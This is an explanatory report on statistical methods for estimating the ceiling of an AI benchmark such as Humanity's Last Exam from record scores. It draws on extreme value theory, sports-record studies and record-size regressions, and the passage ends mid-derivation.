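# Estimating the ceiling of an AI benchmark from its history of record scores

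## What a benchmark's ceiling is

Estimating the ceiling of an AI benchmark means using the scores that AI models have already achieved to infer the highest score that AI could achieve. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, such as a few thousand exam questions with an answer key. Developers and outside testers run a model on all the tasks and report a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. Statisticians have several tools for estimating the ceiling from the scores of many models over the years.

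People use the word "ceiling" for several different things. When the best scores on a test rise quickly for a while and then almost stop rising, the slowdown may suggest a limit or, if the test is broad, even a limit on AI itself. Whether either inference is sound depends largely on which kind of limit is meant.

### Scores, records and the frontier

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of difficult academic questions released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8.0% on the full set, by OpenAI's model o1. Anthropic announced a new model on November 9, 2026, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 74.2% with tools, such as web search and the ability to run code.

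A record is a score higher than every earlier score on the same benchmark. The frontier is the record standing at each date, so it never falls. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, gives scores of 8.0% for o1, 7.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. Taken in that order, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 set new records but Claude 4 Sonnet does not, so the frontier is 8.0%, 8.0%, 21.6% and 25.3%.

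Those models all took the same test in the same way. The test or the way it was taken differed between the 8.0% and the 74.2%, so anyone who draws a line between them should know what changed.

The set of questions in Humanity's Last Exam has changed over time. An earlier draft of the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* describes 3,000 questions. The leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam*, maintained by Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, records a later public set of 2,700 and a final one of 2,500 in April 2025, after the organisers had removed errors and questions that a web search could answer. Scores barely changed between the last two versions. Since then, the Center for AI Safety has also issued HLE-Rolling, a separate version with further corrections and some harder questions. Some published results cover only the questions without images, about 86% of the total. On that subset, Phan and colleagues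 had already reported a best score of 13.4%, from o3-mini, and by April 1, 2025 the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) was 18.57%.

Tools matter more. The web summary *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Refusals can also affect a score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test, although it declined to answer 9% of the questions. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, and these send some biology and cybersecurity questions to a less capable model. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, which tests all models the same way, the top score in late 2026 was 54.80%, almost twenty points below Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2. The two scores alone are not enough to determine how much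 of that gap comes from the model and how much from the test conditions.

The rise is real all the same. Without tools, the best score went from 8.0% to at least 56.8% in about fifteen months.

Scores started low partly because of how the organisers built the test, which affects any extrapolation from the early scores. They tried each proposed question on leading models and kept it only if the models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached human reviewers. Roughly a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so blind guessing could earn nearly 5%, but GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Small changes in scores near zero are therefore poor evidence of progress, as the *Nature* paper warns.

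The other feature is chance. If a model has probability *p* of answering a typical question correctly, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.548 and *n* = 2,500, that is one percentage point, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±2 points, close to the leaderboard's ±1.94. A record broken by half a point may therefore be luck. And since a record is the highest of many noisy scores, it tends to overstate the ability of the model that holds it.

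### Four ceilings

The nominal maximum is the top of the scale, which is 100% on HLE. It follows from how the test is scored, so no data is needed to find it.

The error ceiling is the highest score a correct system can expect on a test when some of the questions or official answers are wrong. If 10 of 100 official answers are wrong, a system that always gives the right answer scores about 90%. For HLE, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of questions. If the official answer were wrong in all those cases, the error ceiling would be near 85%, but in some of them the dissenting expert is surely wrong. Scale Labs calls this ceiling the "noise ceiling" and presents HLE-Rolling as a replacement for HLE once models reach it.

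The endpoint is the highest value that a probability distribution allows. For benchmark scores, it is the best result that today's training methods, with today's range of budgets and data, could produce if repeated without limit. Apart from the luck just described, the endpoint must be at least as high as the best score so far, but how much higher has to be estimated.

The future maximum is the highest score any system could ever reach, including systems built by methods nobody has thought of yet. It cannot be lower than the endpoint of present methods, and it may be much higher.

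Most of the confusion about ceilings comes from treating the endpoint as the future maximum. In January 2025, the best models all scored 8.0% or lower on the full set of HLE questions. Concluding that this kind of model could improve little on HLE might have been a fair guess about the methods behind those models, but as a claim about AI it would have been wrong within months. Phan and colleagues avoided this mistake in the paper that reported the scores, where they called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

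No data exist on a benchmark's future maximum score, so researchers have to use something else in its place. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the ceiling. Reliable estimates of ceilings are rare, so the paper uses the highest score observed so far as the ceiling. This puts the best model at the ceiling of every benchmark by definition, so the paper's measure of saturation depends only on how close together the top models score.

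The index used by Akhtar and colleagues equals exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. On the Scale Labs leaderboard the gap is 54.80 − 44.52 = 10.28 points. They deliberately calculate the uncertainty as if there were only 50 questions instead of 2,500, which gives 9.9 points and an index of 0.34, or "moderate" on their scale. They found high or very high values for 29 of their 60 benchmarks. The index can also be high when all the models do badly. They call this stagnation, and note that such a benchmark may begin to separate models again after a change of method, such as the arrival of models that reason at length or use tools. In this report's terms, the models may have come near an endpoint that can move.

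The usual methods of estimation do not all aim at the same ceiling.

| Kind of estimate | What goes into it | Ceiling it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value statistics | The highest scores among many models | The endpoint |
| Sizes of successive records | The steps from one record to the next | The endpoint |
| Growth curves that level off | The frontier plotted against the date | The future maximum |
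| Frontiers fitted against training compute (the number of calculations spent on training) | The best scores among models trained with similar amounts of compute | A level just under the endpoint, for each amount of compute |
| Repeated attempts at the same problems | Many runs of present models | The endpoint for those models and, once someone inspects the problems that no model solves, the error ceiling |

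A growth curve plots scores against time, which has no end, so the level at which the curve flattens is a prediction about all later systems, whatever inventions they use. This is a much bolder claim than the other methods require, and it is based on the same few dozen data points.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses "ceiling" differently, to mean what a model can do at its best, and "floor" to mean what it does reliably. In its tests, the top five models solved 96% to 98% of a set of easy problems in single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when a model had to solve all four problems in a related group. This distinction is about how consistent existing models are rather than how high scores can go.

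### Draws, endpoints and changing processes

A probability distribution states which values a quantity can take and how likely they are. For a fair die, the values are 1 to 6, each with probability one sixth, so the endpoint, or highest possible value, is 6. Some distributions, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, have no endpoint because any value, however high, has some chance of being exceeded. Percentage scores always have an endpoint because they can't exceed 100, but it may be lower than 100, such as 60 or 85.

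Suppose that present methods yield models whose scores are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 40 and 60. The expected best of *n* scores is then 40 + 20*n*/(*n*+1), which is 58 for nine models and 59.8 for ninety-nine. Someone who didn't know the upper limit was 60 would see the record rise fast, slow down and level off just below it, and could estimate the limit rather well from those records.

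Suppose developers discover a better training method after the ninety-ninth model, so that scores now fall between 55 and 85. The process is then non-stationary, meaning that its probability distribution changes over time. The estimate of 60 was correct for the old method, but five out of six new models will beat it. The observer could not have predicted this change from the first ninety-nine scores, and more scores from the old method would have increased confidence in the estimate without making the change any easier to predict.

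Real scores are also not fully independent. Developers learn from one another's models and often release several versions of the same model, so a hundred leaderboard scores may contain much less information than a hundred independent draws.

### The S-shaped curve and the logit

The other approach fits a curve instead of using random draws. The logistic curve is *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t*−*t*₀))), where *t* is time, *L* is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches (its asymptote), *t*₀ is the date when it is halfway to *L*, and *k* is its steepness. With *L* = 100, *k* = 1 per year and *t*₀ = year 5, the curve is at 12 in year 3, 27 in year 4, 50 in year 5, 73 in year 6, 88 in year 7 and 95 in year 8. The yearly gain grows to 23 points and then shrinks to 7.

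That late slowdown does not necessarily mean that AI is improving more slowly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve of this shape with capability, not time, on the horizontal axis. It gives each model one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for slope. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores at the level of guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. The score follows capability closely only between these extremes. Even if capability rises by the same amount every year, the score therefore still traces an S over time, and the flat top comes from the test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification, but this explanation of the flat top does not depend on that simplification.

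The logit undoes this compression by stretching the scale at both ends. For a score *p* between 0 and 1, it is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, because the second step halves the number of mistakes. The HLE scores of 8.0% and 74.2% become −2.4 and 1.1. A logistic curve that rises towards 100% becomes a straight line on this scale, and 100% itself is at infinity.

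Plotting scores on a logit scale helps show whether a trend is bending, but it assumes that the highest possible score is 100%. If faulty questions cap a test at 85%, record scores will level off towards a logit of 1.7 even while models keep improving, which will look like a slowdown in AI.

### When past records can bound future ones

Past records can set a bound on later ones only if the scores come from the same test under the same conditions. The distribution behind the scores must also stay fixed or change predictably. It must have an endpoint, and enough models must have come near that endpoint for its position to show in the data. A graph that combines results with and without tools breaks the first requirement. A fixed distribution is harder to rule out from scores alone, because a lucky model can always follow a long run of mediocre ones, but a climb from 8.0% to 56.8% without tools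 in fifteen months is very hard to reconcile with it.

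## Estimating an endpoint with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a dataset. Insurers use it to price cover against floods and air disasters worse than any they have already paid for. Applied to benchmark scores, it would estimate the endpoint of present methods, meaning the highest score they could reach. It needs only the top scores and ignores the order in which they were achieved.

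### The tail above a threshold

The calculation begins with a high threshold *u*. The amounts by which the top scores exceed *u* are the excesses, and all lower scores drop out. For any distribution with a well-behaved tail, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to following one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. In this family, the chance that an excess is larger than *y* is

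(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess. The tail shape *ξ*, which many statisticians write as *γ*, determines whether excesses have an upper limit. If *ξ* is negative, the bracket shrinks as *y* grows and reaches zero at *y* = *σ*/|*ξ*|. No excess can be larger than that, so the endpoint is *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|.

The uniform distribution between 40 and 60 from the previous section provides an easy check of the formula. Above a threshold of 55, the excesses spread evenly from 0 to 5. That is a generalized Pareto distribution with *σ* = 5 and *ξ* = −1, and the formula gives 55 + 5/1 = 60.

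When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), so the chance falls by the same factor with every additional *σ* points but never reaches zero. A positive *ξ* gives an even heavier tail, so neither case has an endpoint.

The normal distribution has a limiting shape of zero and no endpoint, but its expected maximum rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the best of 10 draws at an average of 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 at 2.51, and the best of ten billion at only 6.45. So a frontier that has almost stopped rising does not prove that an endpoint exists, and the evidence for one has to come from the spacing of the top scores.

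### Shapes close to zero

Suppose the threshold is 80% and *σ* is 5 points. The endpoint is then 90% if the shape *ξ* is −0.5, 100% if it is −0.25, 130% if it is −0.1, and 180% if it is −0.05. An error of up to 0.05 in the shape keeps the endpoint between 89% and 91% when the true value is −0.5, but can put it anywhere from 113% to 180% when the true value is −0.1. If the margin of error for *ξ* includes zero, the range for the endpoint has no upper bound.

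*Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) gives two estimates of the limit for the men's indoor 1500 metres that differ by about twenty seconds. Both use the personal bests of the same 296 runners, the fastest being 3:31.18. Fitting one extreme value distribution to the whole list gave a shape of −0.06 and an endpoint of 28.33 km/h, or about 3:10.6, but a statistical test rejected this fit. Methods that assume a form only for the tail gave a shape of −0.38 and a limit of 3:30.69.

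One response is to report probabilities for the endpoint instead of a single number. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026), a study of Olympic weightlifting, gives the probability that a ceiling exists, the probability that it lies within 10%, 25% or 50% of the heaviest lifts, and a median.

### The moment estimator

In practice, one has to estimate *ξ* and *σ* from the top results. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan published the moment estimator for this in 1989, and researchers still use it for sports records. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) applies it as follows.

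Sort the results, keep the top *k*, and use the next one down as the threshold *u*. For each of the top *k* results *x*, calculate ln(*x*/*u*). *M*₁ is the mean of these logarithms and *M*₂ is the mean of their squares. Then:

*V* = ½ / (1 − *M*₁²/*M*₂)

*γ* = *M*₁ + 1 − *V*

endpoint = *u* × (1 − *M*₁*V*/*γ*), if *γ* is negative

This is the earlier formula *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*| with *u* × *M*₁ × *V* as the estimate of *σ*.

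The ratio *M*₁²/*M*₂ measures how evenly the top results are spread. It is ½ for exponential excesses, which have no endpoint, and ¾ for excesses spread evenly up to a hard limit. A higher ratio means the results crowd together below some value, which makes *γ* more negative. If one result stands far above the rest, the ratio falls and *γ* rises.

### Five scores worked by hand

Suppose the top five scores on a benchmark are 0.90, 0.86, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.805, and the threshold is 0.80. The logarithms of the scores' ratios to the threshold are 0.1178, 0.0723, 0.0368, 0.0124 and 0.0062. Their mean *M*₁ is 0.0491, and the mean of their squares *M*₂ is 0.00413.

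The ratio *M*₁²/*M*₂ is 0.584, so *V* = 0.5/0.416 = 1.202 and *γ* = 0.049 + 1 − 1.202 = −0.153. The estimated ceiling is 0.80 × (1 + 0.0491 × 1.202/0.153) = 1.109, or about 111%, which is above the test's maximum possible score of 100%.

It is tempting to cut the answer back to 100%, but everyone knew that limit before doing any arithmetic. A different top score, with the other four unchanged, moves the result a long way:

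| Best score | *γ* | Estimated endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.30 | 96% |
| 0.90 | −0.15 | 111% |
| 0.92 | −0.04 | 189% |
| 0.94 | +0.04 | none |

On a test of 200 questions, the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is four correct answers. A score of 0.90 has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the same model could easily have scored either on a different set of similar questions. Chance therefore partly determines whether the estimated ceiling is 96% or 111%.

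The theory also gives a standard error for the shape *γ*. Under the variance formula that Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues quote, it is about 0.98/√*k* when *γ* is near −0.15. For *k* = 5 top results, that is 0.44, and the 95% range runs from roughly −1.0 to +0.7. This range is only a rough guide because the formula is accurate only for large *k*, but it covers everything from a hard limit just above the best score to no limit at all. Distinguishing a shape of −0.15 from zero at the 95% level takes about 160 top results.

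Even estimates from several hundred top values are still quite uncertain. In a bachelor's thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, Gruisen (2017) tested the moment estimator on simulated data with a known shape of −0.20. Each sample had 5,000 draws, and the estimate from the top 362 was −0.247, with a 95% interval from −0.355 to −0.139. For a threshold of 80% and a scale of 5 points, the ends of that interval would put the ceiling at 94% and 116%.

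### The same scores on the logit scale

The method doesn't require percentages, and the logit is an equally reasonable scale for test scores. The five scores become 2.20, 1.82, 1.59, 1.45 and 1.42 in logits, and the threshold becomes 1.39. The moment estimator now gives *γ* = +0.03, which means the estimate has no endpoint on the logit scale. This corresponds to a ceiling of 100%, compared with 111% in the first calculation. If the best score is 0.88, the estimated ceiling is 97% using logits and 96% using percentages.

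The answers differ because a one-point difference in score corresponds to nearly twice as many logits at 0.90 as at 0.80. The gap between the best model and the others therefore looks larger on the logit scale, and a larger gap moves the estimated shape parameter towards zero.

The two scales should give the same endpoint in the limit. If the true endpoint is 85%, for example, the logit is almost a straight line over the last fraction of a point below it, and a linear change of scale doesn't affect the endpoint. An endpoint at exactly 100% is an exception because the logit sends it to infinity. When the two scales give different endpoints for the same five scores, the likely reason is that the scores are too few, and too far below the endpoint, for the theory to apply.

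Athletics also involves a choice of scale, and Einmahl and He convert running times to speeds before they estimate anything. The choice matters little there because the fastest time in their men's data is 9.58 seconds and the 970th is 10.09, and over such a narrow range speed is almost a linear function of time. It matters more for benchmark scores, which spread much more widely.

### How many top results to use

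The analyst also has to choose *k*. If *k* is small, the estimate depends on a few results and varies widely. A large *k* lowers the threshold into the ordinary part of the distribution, where the generalized Pareto form no longer fits, which biases the estimate. The average squared error is the sum of a variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*, and a squared bias, which usually grows with *k*.

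Researchers have handled this trade-off in different ways. Einmahl and Smeets (2009), in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, chose the *k* that minimises an estimate of the average squared error. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues calculated several estimators for every *k* and chose the *k* at which the estimates agreed most closely. Einmahl and He estimated the endpoint for every *k* from 3% to 7% of their data and reported the median.

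Tied results make the shape even harder to estimate. Freakonometrics' *How Fast the Fastest Human Would Run 100m?*, a blog post that reworks the analysis by Einmahl and Smeets, shows a graph of the shape against *k* that is "extremely erratic" because many sprinters share the same time to a hundredth of a second. The usual remedy is to spread tied results evenly over the rounding interval, so that three times of 11.05 seconds become three different times between 11.045 and 11.055. Even after that step, the code in the post fixes the shape at −0.2 and averages only those endpoints that fall between 37.6 and 38 km/h, or 9.57 and 9.47 seconds. Its final answer is therefore steady partly because of the choice of band. Benchmark scores also have ties, because a test with 100 questions can only give whole percentages.

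In simulations, Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues found the behaviour of endpoint estimators "quite erratic", even with samples of up to 5,000. Some estimates fell below the best result in the sample, which a true limit cannot do, so they raised those estimates to match that result. For the men's indoor long jump, two reasonable estimators applied to data from the same 340 athletes gave limits of 8.84 and 9.12 metres.

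### The 100 metres

The 100-metre sprint is one of the best subjects for this method because the distance never changes, timing is precise, and thousands of athletes have run it under nearly the same rules. Three studies, all co-written by John Einmahl of Tilburg University, have estimated the fastest possible time.

The earliest is *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* by Einmahl and Magnus (2006), which appeared in a statistics journal in 2008. It uses one personal best per athlete. According to a Tilburg University press release, the estimated limits for the 100 metres are 9.29 seconds for men, based on 970 athletes, and 10.11 seconds for women, based on 578.

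| Study | Data | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | One personal best each from 970 men and 578 women | 9.29 s | 10.11 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets | Personal bests set from January 1991 to June 2008 | 9.51 s | 10.33 s |
| Einmahl and He | 25,244 times by men and 11,654 by women, 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 s | 10.34 s |

Einmahl and Smeets had no data from after June 2008. The first serious test of their estimate came in 2009, when Usain Bolt ran 9.58 seconds, which was still slower than their limit of 9.51.

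Einmahl and He enlarged the data by taking up to five annual bests from each of 5,618 men and 2,528 women. They estimated shape parameters of about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, which are far enough below zero to give a usable endpoint with this many results. With 95% confidence, they put the men's limit at no lower than 9.49 seconds and the women's at no lower than 10.20. The women's record of 10.49 seconds, set in 1988, falls outside the period they studied but is slower than the estimated limit.

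They describe 9.56 as a 50% bound, meaning the limit is as likely to lie below it as above, and a runner could well beat it one day.

The estimated limit has changed more than the record itself. In 2006, when the men's record was 9.77 seconds, Einmahl and Magnus used data from nearly a thousand sprinters to estimate that it could fall by almost half a second. This was the best estimate available at the time. By 2025 the record had fallen by 0.19 seconds, while the estimated limit had risen by 0.27. The later studies had more data and better methods, so their estimate is more credible.

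None of the three studies takes the more obvious approach of fitting a curve to the list of world records. Einmahl and He avoid it because the list is short, which would make the curve imprecise, and because the curve would extend into the distant future, whereas they want to know how fast someone could run "tomorrow". Einmahl and Magnus likewise limit their question to what is possible given "today's state of the art". The same restriction applies when the method is used for AI.

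### The pole vault

Another of these estimates, for the men's indoor pole vault, has failed. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues used the personal bests of 205 vaulters up to the end of 2007, when the best was 6.15 metres. Their two estimates of the limit were 6.16 and 6.22 metres. They also estimated that between 0.01 and 0.06 vaulters in a further group of 205 would beat 6.15 metres.

In March 2026 Armand Duplantis of Sweden cleared 6.31 metres indoors, nine centimetres above the higher of the two estimated limits. At a meeting in Lausanne that August, he jumped 6.21 metres and Emmanouil Karalis jumped 6.16 (Associated Press, *Mondo Duplantis relishes win at lakeside pole vault event and just misses world record*, 2026), so both men reached the lower one.

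The estimates may have been too low, which is easy to believe with 205 athletes. Or they may have been about right for vaulters as they trained and competed in 2007, and the limit has risen since. It is impossible to tell which from the heights alone. Either way, anyone who took the published figure as the limit of the event in 2011 would have been wrong within fifteen years. The small sample was probably not the only problem, because the estimated shape was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to −0.15, so the data seemed to show a limit quite clearly.

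### Luck in a record

The studies discussed so far treat a result as a direct measure of what the athlete can do. Leonelli questions this for Olympic weightlifting. Each competitor gets three attempts at each of two lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk, and declares the weight before each attempt. The result is the heaviest successful lift. A lifter who succeeds at 185 kg and fails at 190 kg might have managed 188 kg, or might have been lucky at 185 kg.

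His model gives every competitor an unobserved capability for the day. Each attempt succeeds or fails with a probability that depends on how the weight compares with that capability. The model also uses the declared weights as evidence of capability, because lifters know roughly how strong they are. Capabilities above an estimated threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The data are 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes in 141 international competitions from 2017 to 2026.

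For men who weigh 110 kg, the heaviest recent lifts are 200 kg in the snatch and 242 kg in the clean and jerk. Fitting the model to the best lifts alone gives ceilings of 212 and 257 kg, while the full model gives 206 and 245 kg.

The gap arises because the upper end of a list of best lifts contains many lucky successes, which lengthen the tail. Among the top 1% of results, adjusted for bodyweight and year, between 76% and 84% came on days when the lifter's final attempt succeeded, compared with 39% to 49% of all results. Under the model, the lifter's true capability on such days was 0.6 to 2.0 kg below the recorded lift.

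The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Leonelli could not estimate from the competition data how much one lifter varies from attempt to attempt, so he fixed that value using physiological studies. When he let the model estimate it instead, the men's snatch ceiling became infinite. The model also produces fewer very heavy best lifts than actually occur, and he says the gap is, if anything, an upper bound on the bias. For the women's clean and jerk, the difference had the opposite sign, with an estimated ceiling of 180 kg from the best lifts and 187 kg from the full model.

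Leonelli also simulated women's clean and jerk data from a model whose true ceiling was 186.9 kg and tried to recover it. One of ten fits gave no ceiling, and the other nine gave ceilings from 178 to 221 kg. Estimates of the level that one competitor-day in a thousand exceeds varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.9 kg. Such a high quantile lies close to results that people have achieved, while the endpoint depends on the shape of the curve beyond the highest of those results.

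### What the theory assumes about AI leaderboards

All these estimates concern athletes. Applying the method to AI scores requires what the sprint data provide: many independent results, measured in the same way and not selected for being favorable. Leaderboards don't reliably meet any of these requirements.

The most obvious difficulty is that leaderboard scores are not independent. Leaderboards contain developers' successive versions of their own models, as well as copies of published models that other people have trained a little further (fine-tuned) and entered under new names. Suppose two fine-tuned copies of the best model in the worked example are added, each also scoring 0.90. There are now seven top results, three of them at 0.90, and the estimated endpoint falls from 111% to 97%. It falls because the repeated scores look like crowding near a limit, even though the copies provide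 no new information about what AI can do.

Einmahl and Magnus avoided this in athletics by using only one result per athlete. The equivalent for AI would be one score per model family or developer, which would leave very few scores.

The other option is to keep an athlete's repeated results and model the dependence between them. The effect on the estimate depends on whether the athletes are treated as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. Einmahl and He treat their sprinters as fixed, each with a personal limit, and define the ultimate record as the best of those limits. Repeated results then help because they give more information about each sprinter's limit, and allowing for differences between sprinters cuts the variance of the estimate by about 35%. Leonelli treats lifters as a sample from a larger population, so repeated results from one lifter give little information about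 the next. When he modelled the dependence between each lifter's results in the list of best lifts, the probability that the men's clean and jerk has a ceiling fell from almost 1 to 0.79, and the median ceiling rose from 257 to 307 kg.

For AI, the second view seems right in most cases. People who ask about a benchmark's ceiling usually want to know about future models, so a dozen versions of one model should count for little more than a single version.

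This makes the shortage of data worse. Einmahl and He set their main threshold to use about the top 5% of results, or about 1,260 of the men's times. On a leaderboard with 100 models, the top 5% is five scores, as in the worked example. A leaderboard would need about 3,200 independent entries for its top 5% to include the roughly 160 results needed to tell a shape of −0.15 from zero. Some leaderboards for freely downloadable models could collect thousands of entries, but not thousands of separately developed models.

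The scores should all come from a single scoring procedure. Anthropic's own figure for Humanity's Last Exam and the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard differ by almost twenty points, and in the worked example a difference of two points moved the estimated ceiling by fifteen. An analyst would have to discard every score produced under different conditions, including different tools, prompts or limits on thinking time. A leaderboard run by one organisation meets this requirement fairly well if the organisation retests old models whenever it changes its procedure.

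Selective reporting does more harm to the endpoint estimate at the top of the list than at the bottom. The moment estimator uses only the threshold and the scores above it, not the total number of models, so the estimate is unaffected if developers never publish their failures. But a developer may also run a model ten times, or test ten nearly identical versions, and publish only the best score. If the versions are equally good and their random errors are independent, the published score will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or about three points on a 200-question test with a true score near 90%. Keeping a strong model private has the opposite effect, because it makes the tail look shorter than it is.

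This kind of luck is easier to measure in AI than in weightlifting. Leonelli had to take its size from physiology, but anyone with access to a model can run it again, and the number of questions gives a minimum for the error. An analyst could then try to remove the noise before estimating the tail. Gruisen used sports data to test a simple correction that estimates the endpoint as the best result minus *s*√(2 ln *n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the measurement error and *n* is the number of results. For 100 models and an error of one point, this subtracts 3.0 points. The highest of 100 normally distributed errors of that size averages 2.5 points, so the correction subtracts somewhat too much. It also assumes that several models have already come very close to the endpoint, which is the question at issue.

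The theory also assumes that all the results come from one distribution, or from distributions that differ in a way the model can describe. Leonelli allows average strength to drift by a fixed amount each year, and his ceilings apply to 2026. They still depend on the period he chose. When he included results back to 1998, the men's ceilings rose by 4 and 5 kg and the women's by 14 and 9 kg, partly because of very heavy women's lifts from 2009 and 2012 that nobody has approached since. AI scores drift far faster than weightlifting results. If a leaderboard mixes models from three years, the newest models will make up most of the tail, and the estimated ceiling would depend mostly on the correction for the trend.

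The conditions would come closest to holding if a single laboratory trained several hundred small models by one recipe, varying only the random starting values and the order of the training data, and scored each model once on the same long test. The scores would be independent draws from one distribution, with none omitted, and the moment estimator could give a reasonable endpoint for that recipe.

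## What the sizes and timing of records reveal

Extreme value theory needs hundreds of top scores and ignores their order. A list of records includes only the scores that beat all earlier ones, in order and with their dates, so it usually has a dozen entries or fewer. The sizes of the improvements between records may show whether the records are approaching a limit, and the dates show whether the process producing them has stayed the same.

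### Records from an unchanging process

Suppose the scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two are equal. The *n*th score is a record if it is the highest of the first *n*. Each of those *n* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/*n*. The first score is always a record, the second has a chance of one half, and the hundredth has a chance of 1%. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

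1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

If the models were not improving, a thousand scores would produce 7.5 records on average. Krug's *Records in a changing world* gives a formula for the standard deviation, which is about 2.4 in this case. Twenty records on a leaderboard with a thousand entries would therefore be strong evidence that the models had been improving.

The same argument gives the waiting times. After *N* draws, the current record lasts until draw *M* if the highest of the first *M* draws is among the first *N*, which has a chance of *N*/*M*. The record has an even chance of lasting until draw 2*N* and one chance in ten of lasting until draw 10*N*. The chance that the next record comes after draw *N*e^(*x*) is e^(−*x*), so the natural logarithm of the draw number rises by an average of 1 from one record to the next. Both the draw numbers and the gaps between them therefore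 typically grow by a factor of about e, or 2.72. Typical records fall near draws 1, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The ordinary average of the next waiting time is infinite because a few records last extremely long.

Records occur at the same rate whatever the shape of the score distribution, whether it has an endpoint of 60 or no endpoint at all, so the dates of records alone contain no information about a ceiling.

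The sizes of the improvements between records provide information about the ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between 40 and 60, a new record falls on average halfway between the old record and 60, so the expected distance to the endpoint halves with each record. If the scores have a generalized Pareto tail of shape −0.2, about the value that Einmahl and He estimated for male sprinters, each record closes one sixth of the remaining distance on average. If the tail is exponential, there is no endpoint, and every improvement has the same average size.

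Real records rarely behave like draws from a fixed distribution. For example, the men's 100-metre record fell every year from 2005 to 2009. In *On the Records* (2017), Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues collected 171 histories with at least ten records each, from Olympic events to supercomputers and giant pumpkins. They simulated repeated draws from a fixed distribution, and the results resembled almost none of the real histories.

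Records can keep coming because the number of attempts grows or because the attempts get better. Krug describes a model of each kind. In the first, by Yang, each athlete's performance is one random draw, and the population grows by 8% between Olympic Games. The chance of a record at each Games is then the newest athletes' share of all athletes so far, which is 0.08/1.08, or 7.4%. Athletes broke Olympic records much more often than that. In the second model, by Ballerini and Resnick, the average performance rises steadily, and the chance of a record also settles at a constant level.

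### A regression on the size of each improvement

The main study of AI records is *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023), by two researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. They wanted to forecast records on AI benchmarks, but the longest benchmark history in their data had only 14 records. They therefore began with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a computer game as fast as possible. A public website keeps speedrunning records, and 25 categories of popular games had at least 50 records each, 1,731 in total.

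Their regression relates the size of an improvement to how many records came before it:

ln ln(*R*ₜ/*R*ₜ₊₁) = *α* + *β* ln *t* + *ε*

Here *R*ₜ is the *t*th record time and *ε* is random scatter. The inner logarithm is close to the fractional improvement: a fall from 100 seconds to 98 gives 0.020. Without the outer logarithm, and leaving out the scatter, the equation becomes

improvement = e^*α* × *t*^*β*

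so e^*α* is the typical size of the first improvement and *β* determines how fast later ones shrink. If *β* is −1, the tenth improvement is a tenth of the first. If *β* is −0.5, it is about a third.

Each category has its own *α* and *β*, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions shared by all categories. This random effects model uses data from the other categories to help estimate *α* and *β* for a category with a short history.

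### When the improvements have a finite sum

The records approach a limit above zero only if all the future improvements add up to a finite amount. Replacing the sum by an integral, the total logarithmic improvement up to record *T* is

e^*α* × (*T*^(*β*+1) − 1)/(*β* + 1)

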